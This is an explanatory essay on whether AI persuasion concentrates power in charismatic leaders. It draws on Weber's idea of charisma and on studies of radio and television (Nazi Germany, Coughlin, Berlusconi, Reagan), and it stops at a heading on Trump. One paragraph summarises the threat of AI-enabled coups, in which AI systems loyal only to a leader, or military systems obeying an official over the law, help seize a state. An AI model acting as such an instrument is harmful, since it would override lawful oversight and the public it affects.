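# Does AI persuasion shift political power toward individual charismatic leaders?

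## What would it mean for AI to shift power toward a charismatic leader?

AI persuasion is the use of AI to change people's political attitudes or behaviour through text, voice, images or conversation. Most current interest is in large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can then write and converse. A chatbot is an LLM with a conversational interface. Campaigns, governments and private citizens can use these systems to argue for a policy, a party or a candidate. Some people fear that this will concentrate influence in individual leaders whose followers believe in them personally. People have long made a similar claim about broadcasting, and the usual example is Hitler's use of radio.

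### Charismatic authority

The idea of a charismatic leader comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he first distinguished power from authority. Power is the probability that a person can carry out his will despite resistance, on whatever basis. Authority is narrower, because it requires that a given group of people will probably obey a command and that they see the person giving it as entitled to do so. Weber then sorted authority by why people accept it.

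Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. A tax inspector can demand a tax return but not a personal favour. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever occupies a position that custom has made sacred, such as a patriarch or a prince, and custom binds that person too. Charismatic authority rests on the leader alone. Followers obey because they trust in that person's revelation, heroism or exemplary character. Weber took the word from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. He warned that these types rarely occur in pure form in history.

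Weber held that recognition by followers decides whether a leader has charisma, regardless of whether the leader really has any gifts. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. By this definition, a politician whom software made look exceptional would be charismatic if people believed it. Zadeh points out in *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma* that in everyday speech the word instead means a kind of personal magnetism. The psychologist John Antonakis works closer to that everyday sense. He and his colleagues have broken charismatic speaking down into twelve tactics, including metaphors, rhetorical questions and gestures, and have trained an algorithm to score speeches for charisma. When Zadeh asked him to try it on ChatGPT, a speech in the style of Winston Churchill scored very well, but one that the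 chatbot had simply been told to make "charismatic" scored about average. So AI can supply at least some of the technique, though these scores don't measure whether an audience would become devoted to the speaker.

Charismatic authority is also fragile. Weber called it "foreign to all rules", and it has no career officials or hierarchy. If the leader fails for long, and above all if the followers stop benefiting, they tend to stop believing in the leader, who then loses authority.

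Weber drew one more line that bears directly on AI. Skill in discussion, he wrote, gives a person influence, and influence is not yet authority. Authority begins where people carry out commands as commands, whatever their content. A chatbot that talks a voter round to a candidate has produced influence. Something further has to happen before that voter will follow the candidate anywhere. (Some recent writing applies Weber's types to the machines themselves. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) proposes a "rational-technical" authority that AI systems draw from their apparent precision. That concerns deference to AI, which could just as well weaken politicians.)

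### Votes, party and limits

A leader can gain votes, dominate a party, or escape the institutions that are supposed to limit him. Each can happen without the others, but people who worry about strong leaders often treat them as the same thing. Political scientists use the term "personalisation of politics" for a shift of attention, votes or power from parties and institutions to individual politicians, which can cover all three.

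*Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) describes a case that shows the difference. In Britain after 1868, the Liberals built a "caucus", a network of local electoral associations with paid officials, to organise a much larger electorate. Its members expected the first outcome, in which the leader's personality brings in votes, and with them seats and jobs. The caucus then became so attached to William Gladstone that when he took up home rule for Ireland, it backed him on his word and deserted Joseph Chamberlain, who had helped create it. This loyalty gave Gladstone mastery of the party. Weber went further and wrote that a leader with such a machine stands above Parliament as a kind of dictator. This overstates Gladstone's power, because the House of Commons rejected his home rule bill in 1886 and he lost the election that followed. Weber also noted that work in parliamentary committees trained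 British leaders and weeded out "mere demagogues".

The gravest outcome, and the hardest to recognise, is that a leader escapes the limits on his power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems can enable authoritarian rule, reviews older literature that defines such rule by little pluralism, little competition, or an executive who answers to nobody. Many scholars hold that authoritarian rulers achieve this by undermining the electorate, the courts and the media, while others think they keep these institutions and use them. If the second group is even partly right, the survival of parliaments and courts does not show that a leader is still limited, and it makes more sense to ask whether anyone can still refuse or remove him.

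### Five links

The claim that AI persuasion shifts power toward charismatic leaders needs five things to be true together.

1. AI persuades. Contact with an AI persuasion tool changes what people think or do, compared with what they would have thought or done anyway, and the change lasts long enough to matter.
2. It reaches people who matter politically. These might be undecided voters in a close race, or party members choosing a leader. Paid volunteers in an online study may be neither.
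3. It builds support for a person and not only for a policy. A voter whom a chatbot converts to lower tariffs becomes available to every candidate who wants lower tariffs.
4. Rivals cannot cancel it. Opponents can usually buy or download similar models, and their messages may offset the leader's.
5. The support becomes power, in the form of office, control of a party or freedom from limits.

One weak link weakens the whole claim. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of holding and that the chances are independent. The probability that all five hold is then about 33%. If one link's chance drops to 20% and the others stay the same, that probability drops to about 8%. Real links are not independent, because a leader who already controls the main platforms can use them both to reach more people and to shut out rivals. A link can also hold only partly. But the arithmetic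 shows why even very strong experimental results on persuasion cannot settle the question by themselves.

AI could also help a leader gain power without popular devotion. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher, discusses coups by heads of government who command AI systems loyal only to them. In *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes military systems that obey an official rather than the law, which a small group might use to seize a state without help from anyone else. This danger may be larger than the one examined here, but evidence about persuasion does little to confirm or refute it.

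### Where the worry came from

Concern about AI persuasion as a political force predates ChatGPT, but early texts focus less on leaders than one might expect. In *Persuasion Tools*, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined tools that would test and refine propaganda, choose what people read, converse with a target or coach a human persuader. His account focuses on ideologies. He thought the balance among them might not change if all had equally good tools, but he expected large movements to have better access because they have more money and data. He therefore predicted fewer, stronger and more unified ideologies. He also expected whoever controls the tools to gain power, and democracies to be at a disadvantage against autocracies. He does not argue that individual leaders would gain at the expense of their own parties or movements. He was tentative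 about all of these predictions, and expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve.

Beth Barnes's "Risks from AI persuasion" (2021), which drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertising does. Personal attention is hard to provide to many people, but AI companions and assistants would make it easy. Barnes's worst cases are stable authoritarianism and a society split into isolated ideological groups. The essay treats charisma mostly as a property of the AI. One of its benchmarks for highly competent persuasion is a charismatic avatar that about half of its listeners come to trust above other sources. Human leaders feature most prominently in a scenario set ten years ahead, where people with money or technical skill use tuned models to found cults, and television preachers give followers an AI version of themselves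 to talk to. In that scenario, about 1% of the population donates to such a group or chats regularly with its AI. Barnes rated persuasion as perhaps ten times less serious than the standard fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argue that AI would shift persuasive power toward those best able to use it, much as the internet helped certain politicians. They say that AI expertise, money, data and the weight of regulation would decide who gains. Charisma is not among these factors, so on this account a party with good data would do well even without a charismatic leader. Hadshar lists persuasion, along with surveillance and control technologies, as something that could let authoritarian leaders already in power entrench their rule. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that political actors can now shape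 attitudes by generating masses of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without elaborate psychological profiles.

The claim about charismatic leaders thus seems to combine an older fear about broadcasting with a newer one about persuasion tools. That doesn't count against the claim, but it does mean that these authors have given much less attention to the third link, from policy to person, and the fifth, from support to power, than to the first.

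### How researchers measure persuasion

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to a treated group, which receives a message, or a control group, which does not. The effect is the difference between the groups afterwards. Many studies report it in percentage points, which can mean either a difference in the share of people choosing an option, such as 42% against 40% voting for a candidate, or a difference in average answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone's rating of a leader rises from 20 to 24, the average rises by four points, but possibly nobody changes their vote.

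Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. A 5-point shift on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25 and a 0.3-point shift on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 are both shifts of 0.2 SD. The conversion makes the sizes of the two shifts comparable, but it doesn't measure how many votes either would change.

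Researchers can't randomly assign television channels to a country, so they look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of geography or timing stands in for random assignment. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the field, describes a well-known example, the arrival of the American channel Fox News on local cable systems between 1996 and 2000. After the researchers who studied it allowed for certain differences between towns, which towns got the channel before the 2000 election was largely a matter of chance. They could then compare the vote in 9,256 towns with and without it.

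Such comparisons raise a further difficulty, since most people in a town with Fox News never watch it. The persuasion rate corrects for this. It estimates the share of people reached by a message who change their choice, among those who would not have made that choice anyway:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate.
- yT and yC are the shares of the treated and control groups that make the choice in question, for example voting for the leader.
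- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that the message reaches.
- y0 is the share that would make the choice if there were no message at all. Where researchers cannot observe it, they use yC instead.

Suppose a leader's broadcasts raise exposure from 0% to 50%, and support rises from 40% to 42%. Dividing the rise in support, 0.02, by the rise in exposure, 0.5, and then by the share of voters who did not already support the leader, 0.6, gives about 6.7%. In a town of 1,000 voters, the broadcasts would reach 500 people, including 300 who would not otherwise have backed the leader, and 20 of those 300 would change sides.

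Adjusting for exposure can change the comparison between studies a good deal. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare three studies of partisan news, covering Fox News, the independent Russian channel NTV, and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. The effects on the vote differed widely, at 0.4, 2.2 and 11.2 percentage points respectively. After adjustment for exposure, the persuasion rates were closer together, at 11.6%, 10.2% and 20%.

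An error in estimating exposure therefore produces an error in the persuasion rate. *Blameocracy* (2025), which examines how politicians' use of blame on Twitter affects donations, gives a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have. If it reached only a tenth of them, the same data imply a rate of about 9.45%. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, object to the formula itself. People choose what to watch, so those who tune in when a channel arrives may differ from everyone else. The formula divides the effect on these viewers by the unconvinced share of the whole population, so the result may not be the true rate for any actual group. With the usual proxy for y0, it can even exceed 100%. According to the abstract of the journal version, the common measure often overstates the causal rate.

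A high persuasion rate adds little political power if the message reaches few voters. If the broadcasts in the example had reached 5% of voters instead of 50%, the same rate of 6.7% would have moved the vote by only 0.2 points. The rate also leaves out people who already support the leader. A tool that turned lukewarm supporters into devotees would have a persuasion rate of zero, even though Weber's charismatic authority rests on devotion. Kokotajlo expected movements to use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders.

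## Did radio bring demagogues to power?

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they did, without radio. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Some historians think Nazi propaganda mattered as much as he said, but others think his boasts misled later writers into overrating it.

Hitler's voice on the radio can't have put him in office, because the Nazis had almost no access to radio before he became chancellor. Even so, their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, then slipped to 33.1% in November. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, after negotiations with the former chancellor Franz von Papen. Radio could still have helped Hitler turn a shaky chancellorship into a dictatorship, and economists have found a way to test that.

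### Who controlled German radio

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compiled a list of politicians' appearances on German radio from 1923 to March 1933. From 1926 a regulation banned political content, and stations mostly broadcast music, plays, lectures and sport. This changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The government used radio to campaign against the referendum, and from then on political programmes took the government's side.

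In the 1930 election campaign, all the major parties got radio airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. When Hitler ran for president against Hindenburg in spring 1932, only Hindenburg got airtime. Nazis spoke on the radio three times before the July 1932 election, when Papen wanted closer ties with them, but not at all before the November election.

After Hitler's appointment, the Nazis shut every party off the radio except their own and their nationalist coalition partner. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March 1933, Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times, having never done so before. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, compared with four in the previous ten years, and their coalition partner got 12. Papen's government had made this easier in the second half of 1932 by putting the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordering a daily hour for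 government speakers. Hitler took over this centralised system, which earlier governments had used to keep him off the air.

### How reception identifies the effect

Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in each of 958 districts from the position, frequency and power of every transmitter and the terrain in between. They did this rather than compare radio owners with everyone else because owners tended to be richer and more urban. Engineers use the same model for calculating signal strength, and Crabtree and Kern (2018), in *Using Electromagnetic Signal Propagation Models for Radio and Television Broadcasts*, note that measurements on the ground have repeatedly confirmed its predictions. Within a certain range, districts with a stronger signal had more radio subscriptions.

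The authorities had not scattered transmitters at random, however. They had put them where they would reach the most listeners, which meant in or near big cities. The researchers therefore allowed for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupations, unemployment and earlier votes. Their best protection is the change in what the stations broadcast. Stripped down, the main equation is:

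Nazi vote share = b × slant × exposure + district effect + election effect + other factors

- Exposure is the strength of radio reception in a district at a given election.
- Slant is the political direction of the programmes. It is 0 in 1928, −1 from 1930 to 1932, when they favoured the government, and +1 in March 1933, when they favoured the Nazis.
- The district effect absorbs anything permanent about a place, and the election effect absorbs national swings.
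- b is the quantity of interest. If it is positive, radio moved votes in whichever direction the programmes leaned.

An unmeasured difference between districts could produce a false result only if its effect reversed when the programmes' political slant did. Repression might fit this pattern. In early 1933 the new government arrested Communist leaders and broke up opponents' meetings, and if this happened mostly in well-connected cities, it could look like an effect of radio. Adjusting for city size and earlier votes makes this less likely but probably can't rule it out.

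The table shows radio's estimated effect where the predicted share of households with a subscription was 8.2 percentage points higher. For 1930 and 1933, that is the effect on the change in the Nazi vote since the previous election.

| Election | Political content on the radio | Effect on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | No detectable effect |
| September 1930 | For the government, with no airtime for Nazis or Communists | 1.8 points lower |
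| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 1.0 point higher |

Radio's estimated effect changes sign between 1930 and 1933 even if one uses a single map of reception for the whole period, which leaves out any changes in the transmitters. Since new transmitters do not explain the reversal, new programmes probably do.

Adena and colleagues also estimate that, with no radio at all, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2% in September 1930, and 41.0% instead of 43.9% in March 1933. These estimates extrapolate beyond the data, because even the worst-served district had some subscribers. But if the estimate for 1933 is roughly right, five weeks of Nazi radio accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain since November. It may also have given the government its majority, since the Nazis and their nationalist partners together won only about 52%. By then, though, the government had suspended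 most civil liberties, and it is unclear how much it still needed a majority.

Nazi radio propaganda also had a lower persuasion rate than the earlier broadcasts against extremists. The rate for the message not to vote for extremists was 36.8% in 1930, while the rate for the Nazis' own message in 1933 was only about 9% to 10%. Both figures assume four listening voters per subscription, and they change considerably if that assumption is wrong. The Nazis also had less time, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to turn voters against a party than to win them over to one, since voters who reject a party can choose any other or stay at home.

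### Joining, informing and prior beliefs

Party membership is a better sign than a vote of the devotion that Weber had in mind. In 1932 radio had no detectable effect on how many people joined the Nazi party. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was better, and the estimates imply that radio accounted for 58% of new members. That figure is again based on a comparison with a hypothetical Germany without radio, and it comes from a sample of membership cards. People also had selfish reasons to join a party that had just taken over the state, and they heard on the radio every day that it had. So it seems unlikely that all of these new members were converts.

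Before 1933, radio had no clear effect on attacks and harassment against Jews, but in 1933 and 1934 they were more common where reception was better. For the later 1930s, Adena and colleagues found 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and 21% more deportations of Jews before 1942 where the signal was one standard deviation stronger. Many of these deportations began with a denunciation by neighbours. They found no significant effect on the destruction of synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised most of it.

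The effects differed sharply between towns. Among towns that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century, the researchers compared those whose inhabitants attacked it during the Black Death with those whose inhabitants did not. In towns with a pogrom, the effect of Nazi radio on letters and deportations was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In towns without one, a signal one SD stronger reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Radio also had a larger effect where antisemitism was already strong as measured by the vote for a far-right party in 1924, which is useful because pogroms six centuries earlier may seem a strange measure of what people believed in 1937.

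Adena and colleagues conclude from the reduction in persecution that at least part of the broadcasts' effect was persuasion, and that listeners who knew the message to be false may have thought worse of the regime for it. If the broadcasts had worked only by signalling that nobody would punish persecution, they should not have reduced it anywhere.

A ruler who controls radio can also use it for repression. A working paper by Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth found roughly 40% more arrests where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, according to the abstract given in Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*.

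### Did Hitler's speeches win votes?

Nazi radio in 1933 carried Hitler's speeches alongside other government programming, so reception maps cannot show how much Hitler himself contributed. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, came closer to isolating his effect by studying the places where he spoke in person. He made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and March 1933, to crowds totaling at least 4.5 million. If oratory ever wins elections, it should have done so here, because Hitler had a reputation as a spellbinding speaker, used loudspeakers and aircraft, and campaigned far more than any rival.

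The Nazis chose his venues with care, which complicates the comparison. He tended to speak in populous counties and, from 1932, near airfields. Goebbels often spoke in the same places. Selb and Munzert used such factors to estimate each county's chance of a visit. They then paired counties within ten kilometres of a speech with similar counties further away, and compared how the vote changed in each from one election to the next:

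effect = change in visited counties − change in matched counties

Suppose the Nazi share rose by 15 points where Hitler spoke and by 14 points in the matched counties. The estimated effect of his visit would be one point, and the other 14 would come from causes that affected the whole country.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches are within one percentage point of zero, and few are statistically significant. The effects did not clearly vary with the number of visits or the size of the crowd. In 1930, turnout in the counties he visited fell by 2.4 points relative to the matched counties, and the Communists apparently lost votes as a result. The fall in turnout may reflect the violence that accompanied Nazi rallies more than anything Hitler said.

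The exception is the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg did not campaign, and his decree limited everyone else to six days of campaigning. Hitler flew to 21 rallies in that time. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* estimates that he gained one to two percentage points in the areas where he spoke. He still lost to Hindenburg, 53% to 36.7%.

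This design can only detect local differences, so it would miss the effect of Hitler's fame if that raised the Nazi vote equally everywhere. Selb and Munzert think this is not a serious problem, because most of the press was hostile or local and the party's own national newspaper sold poorly. That seems a good answer for news of a particular speech, but a weaker one for a reputation built up over years. They also had too few membership records to tell whether people joined the party after hearing him. The study is strong evidence against the idea that Hitler talked crowds into voting for him, but it does not test his hold over people who were already Nazis, which is closer to charisma in Weber's sense.

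In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, the two researchers say Hitler's charisma as a speaker mattered less than the conditions of the time. Their article lists mass unemployment, weak institutions and little support for democracy among those conditions. They base this comparison on other people's research, since their own data only cover the speeches.

### Father Coughlin and the broadcasters' code

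Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from outside Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression came. CBS made him a national figure in 1930 but dropped him a year later, after he refused to tone down his attacks on bankers and other elites. He then built his own network by buying time from individual stations. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million weekly listeners. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a liar and had co-founded the Union Party, which ran William Lemke against him. Coughlin had no government behind him, so he is in some ways a better test than Hitler of what one gifted speaker can do on the radio.

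Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured exposure to Coughlin with the same kind of signal model, but used differences in terrain because Coughlin's stations were mostly in big cities. For each county, Wang calculated the real signal and what it would have been if the earth were perfectly smooth. By holding the smooth-earth signal constant, he compared counties at similar distances from similarly powerful transmitters, where a ridge happened to block the broadcast to one and not the other. In the 1,978 counties he compared, all outside the South, the variation in signal caused by terrain had no clear link with how people had voted from 1920 to 1932.

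In 1936, Roosevelt's share of the vote, which averaged 57%, was about 2.4 percentage points lower where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said this amounts to a persuasion rate of about 28%, compared with 6% to 20% in most studies of news media. Coughlin's message, like the German government's in 1930, was directed against someone, which may partly explain the high rate.

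Coughlin was much less successful at moving these voters to his own candidate, Lemke. Most of Roosevelt's loss went to the Republican, Alf Landon, who gained about two points. In the online appendix, Wang estimates that Lemke gained only about 0.2 points in counties with an average share of Catholics, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where the Catholic share was one standard deviation higher, he gained about 1.1 points. So Coughlin could take votes from Roosevelt, but his listeners outside his own religious community did not follow him to a new party. A broadcaster whose favourite leads a major party does not face this obstacle. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) found in *Competing for Attention* that counties with more exposure to the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh voted more heavily for Donald Trump.

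By 1938 Coughlin was openly antisemitic and defending Nazi Germany. Wang's dissertation, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020), finds that cities where his signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. In an appendix check, the same signal does not predict where a similar group had branches in 1934, before Coughlin turned to open antisemitism, which supports a causal reading. Counties with a stronger signal also bought 17% fewer war bonds per person in 1944.

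The effect on Roosevelt's vote grew to about 3.0 points in 1940 and 3.4 in 1944, then faded over the following decades. It peaked four years after Coughlin had left the air, which is a little surprising. Coughlin may have changed how listeners saw the Democrats for good, or something else about these counties may have turned them against Roosevelt during the war. Wang calculates that Roosevelt would have lost in 1944 if every state's exposure had been one standard deviation higher. This gives a sense of the effect's size, but nobody could have raised exposure that much.

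Coughlin lost his radio career because he depended on stations he didn't own. In late 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, adopted a code that barred stations from discussing controversial issues in sponsored programmes. Coughlin paid for his airtime, so the rule covered all his broadcasts, and many believe the association wrote it with him in mind. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and by spring 1940 he was off the air.

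Coughlin still had a weekly newspaper, until the federal government barred it from the mail as seditious in 1942. That year his Church superiors told him to give up either politics or the priesthood, and he gave up politics. Decades later, according to PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022), he said that the people would have supported him if he had resisted, but that he "didn't have the heart left, for my church had spoken". In Weber's terms, a man with a huge personal following gave way to the authority of an office. He never asked his listeners to back him against the bishops, so nobody can know whether they would have.

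### Roosevelt's radio talks

Roosevelt is the usual democratic example of a leader whom radio made stronger. He gave the first of his "fireside chats" in March 1933, eight days after taking office, and went on to win three more elections. Radio's part in those victories is hard to separate from other causes, because he was also an incumbent whose government was spending heavily on relief, and then a wartime president. The national networks carried his talks across the country, so researchers have much less variation in reception to study than they do for Coughlin.

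To check the Coughlin result, Wang also measured exposure to NBC and CBS stations that did not carry the priest, and found that it made no detectable difference to Roosevelt's vote in 1936. If network radio had given Roosevelt a large advantage, it might have shown up there. But the networks carried his opponents too, and Wang was not trying to measure the effect of the president's talks, so Roosevelt's case is suggestive at most.

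### What mattered most

The best-supported explanation is that radio's political effect depended on who controlled it. German radio hurt the Nazis for as long as their opponents ran it, so the medium did not inherently favor demagogues. Radio did give speakers reach, and Coughlin, a parish priest, could hardly have found 30 million listeners any other way. But he had that reach only while station owners were willing to sell him airtime.

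The audience's beliefs were probably the next most important factor. Depending on those beliefs, the same broadcast could help or hurt the broadcaster's cause, and more airtime does not seem to have changed that. Coughlin's influence was greatest among Catholics, and Wang found it weaker in counties where more people could read.

The role of the speaker's own talent is less clear, because the evidence on Hitler and Coughlin conflicts. One possible reason is that Hitler's rallies each lasted a single evening and often drew people who already agreed with him, while Coughlin spoke to the same households every Sunday for years. Another is that Coughlin was attacking a president, which is easier than winning votes for oneself. Neither study can separate these explanations from differences in talent.

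The German case suggests that Hitler gained control of radio by coming to power, and that radio then helped him stay in power. Coughlin, who broadcast but held no office, reduced Roosevelt's vote but never came close to governing.

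## Did television and social media favour individual leaders over parties?

A radio programme costs about the same to make whether a thousand people tune in or a million, so a parish priest like Coughlin could address 30 million Americans. The same is true of television, which also shows the speaker's face. An economic theory of how such technologies affect people who compete for an audience gives the clearest reason to expect television to favour a few leaders over the parties behind them.

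### The superstar model

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that a handful of performers earn much more than others who are almost as good when two conditions hold. First, audiences don't accept quantity as a substitute for quality, so several mediocre concerts do not replace one good one. Second, a performer can serve a larger audience at little extra cost.

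Suppose fifty towns each have a theatre with 1,000 seats and a resident singer. Tickets cost £1, except that the best singer in the country can charge £1.10. She earns £1,100 a night and the others earn £1,000. Then television lets her sing to all fifty towns. If everyone prefers her at £1.10 to the local singer at £1, she earns £55,000 and the other forty-nine earn nothing. In reality some of them would cut their prices and keep part of their audience. But she would still have most of the market, although she earned only 10% more than the others before television and nobody's singing has changed.

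Rosen thought that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their incomes suggest. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, points out that economists disagree about this. In his theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others. A performer with no special gift can then become a star because slightly more people happened to know of them at the start. This is closer to Weber's view that charisma depends on recognition by others.

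In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2023) tested the model using the spread of American television. In the 1940s and early 1950s, stations filmed shows locally, so a new station gave a town's entertainers a much larger audience. Koenig compared entertainers' pay across places as stations opened. According to Koenig's 2020 slides, the rollout stopped unexpectedly because the government issued no new licences between 1948 and 1952. Some places therefore had to wait for a station for reasons unrelated to their entertainers.

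Where a television station opened, pay rose most for the top entertainers and fell for those below star level. In a 2019 draft, Koenig estimated that top entertainers' audiences grew nearly fourfold and that the top 1%'s share of income rose by 50%, while a later draft puts the audience growth at nearly threefold. Once videotape moved filming to the national level, the effect on local incomes disappeared, according to the American Economic Association. This supports the model, because local stations that showed national programmes no longer enlarged local entertainers' audiences.

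Politics meets Rosen's conditions only partly. A country can have only one president, so two mediocre candidates do not add up to a good one, and a politician who does well on television can reach every voter at once. But many voters stay with their party whoever leads it, and parties supply things that no star can supply alone, such as candidates in every district. So the model gives better grounds for expecting attention to concentrate on a few politicians than for expecting votes or power to follow. (AI may fit the model less well than broadcasting, since a star's rivals can use it to improve their own performances.)

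### Berlusconi's channels

Italy banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only at the local level. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman, avoided this limit by having formally independent local stations show the same programmes at the same time. By 1984 he owned three such networks, which later became Mediaset. That October, judges ordered his transmitters confiscated because the Constitutional Court had ruled these arrangements illegal. The government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, lifted the restrictions by emergency decree. In 1985 about half of Italians could receive his channels with a good signal, and by the end of 1990, 98% could.

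*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared towns that received Berlusconi's channels by 1985 with similar towns that received them later. In those years, about 63% of the channels' airtime was light entertainment and 27% was films. They had no newscasts until 1991, when nearly everyone could already watch them. By his own account, Berlusconi did not intend to enter politics until 1992 or 1993, so he probably did not place his transmitters to win votes.

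Like Wang in the Coughlin study, Durante and colleagues used differences in reception caused by terrain, in their case across about 8,100 municipalities. They also adjusted for income and education, because better-off towns tended to have better reception. After these adjustments, the 1985 signal was not clearly linked to how towns voted in any election from 1976 to 1992.

In 1994, Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, won about 0.85 percentage points more where the 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in the next four elections, up to 2008. These numbers look small partly because everyone eventually got the channels, so the comparison is between roughly seven years of early exposure and four. If every year of exposure adds the same amount, Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994 without the entertainment television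 of the 1980s. Durante and colleagues also estimate that Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of the 463 single-member seats it contested with its main rival that year, assuming the rival coalition would have gained whatever Forza Italia lost.

Most of the effect came from people who first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55, the two groups that watched the most television. Support for Berlusconi was nearly ten points higher in both groups, but apparently for different reasons. Those who had the channels as children scored lower on numeracy and literacy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi, who used simpler language than other politicians. The older viewers became attached to the channels and went on to watch their news, which favoured him heavily.

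Berlusconi's fame seems to have mattered less than his ownership of the channels and what he showed on them. He did not host the game shows, but ownership made the slanted news possible, and he kept the channels because a friendly government changed the law. Entertainment without any propaganda seems to have affected the younger viewers, and that effect was not tied to him. In 2013, when Forza Italia's advantage had vanished, the same towns gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo, though that estimate is only just statistically significant. Five Star opposed Berlusconi's side along with the rest of the political establishment, and according to the American Economic Association's summary, survey data did not show Mediaset's viewers becoming more conservative. In a 2017 draft, Durante and colleagues wrote that the two parties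 shared "an utter dependence on a charismatic and media-savvy leader".

Forza Italia is an extreme case of a leader dominating a party, since Berlusconi founded it three months before the 1994 election, with few members and hardly any local branches. He could do this because corruption scandals had just destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for years. Television didn't cause that collapse, and the study doesn't show how he would have done against a strong Christian Democratic party.

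### Reagan's Sunday evenings

From 1954 to 1962, Ronald Reagan hosted *General Electric Theater*, a half-hour drama series with no political content that CBS broadcast every Sunday. He introduced each episode and sometimes acted in it. When the programme began, fewer than half of American counties received a CBS signal. In *The Political Premium of Television Celebrity*, Xiong (2021) used this uneven coverage to estimate how eight years of exposure affected Reagan's later career, again relying on differences in terrain.

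According to the American Economic Association's *Celebrity politics* (2021), one standard deviation more exposure to Reagan's television show was associated with a vote share 2.18 percentage points higher in the 1976 Republican primary and 1.37 points higher in the 1980 presidential election. Neither effect decided the result, since Reagan lost the nomination in 1976 and won the presidency by almost ten points in 1980. But the 1980 effect is striking because the show had been off the air for 18 years.

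*Regression 4* (Toyama, 2021), a set of lecture slides on the study, describes two checks. CBS reception did not predict Republican votes in comparable elections when Reagan wasn't running. Reception of the other two networks, NBC and ABC, did not predict votes for Reagan, so the result does not simply reflect his popularity among people who watched a lot of television.

Xiong puts the persuasion rate in 1980 at about 12%. This must rest on a broad definition of the audience, because a one-standard-deviation increase in signal raised the share of households watching the programme by only 2.47 points. If those were the only people exposed, the formula given earlier would produce a rate above 100%. Over eight years, many more people would have seen Reagan at some point than watched on an average Sunday. The vote effect does not depend on how the audience is defined, so it is more reliable than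 the persuasion rate.

Xiong also used surveys to test whether the show had only made Reagan's name more familiar. It made voters who knew little about politics more likely to recognise him. It did not have that effect on well-informed voters, but they also thought better of him. In counties with good CBS reception, people old enough to have watched were more likely to give his personal qualities as their reason for supporting him. This link did not appear among people born after the programme began. The show's favourable presentation of Reagan therefore probably helped him more than name recognition alone. The show mattered less where voters already knew him as a politician. Toyama reports no significant effect in California, where he had been governor, although the sample there is small.

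Xiong told the American Economic Association that people could compete in elections by building "a strong personal brand through entertainment media" instead of offering substantive policies. His evidence about Reagan is good, but it comes from a time when American viewers had three networks to choose from and no way to look up what else Reagan had done.

### Trump and "The Apprentice"

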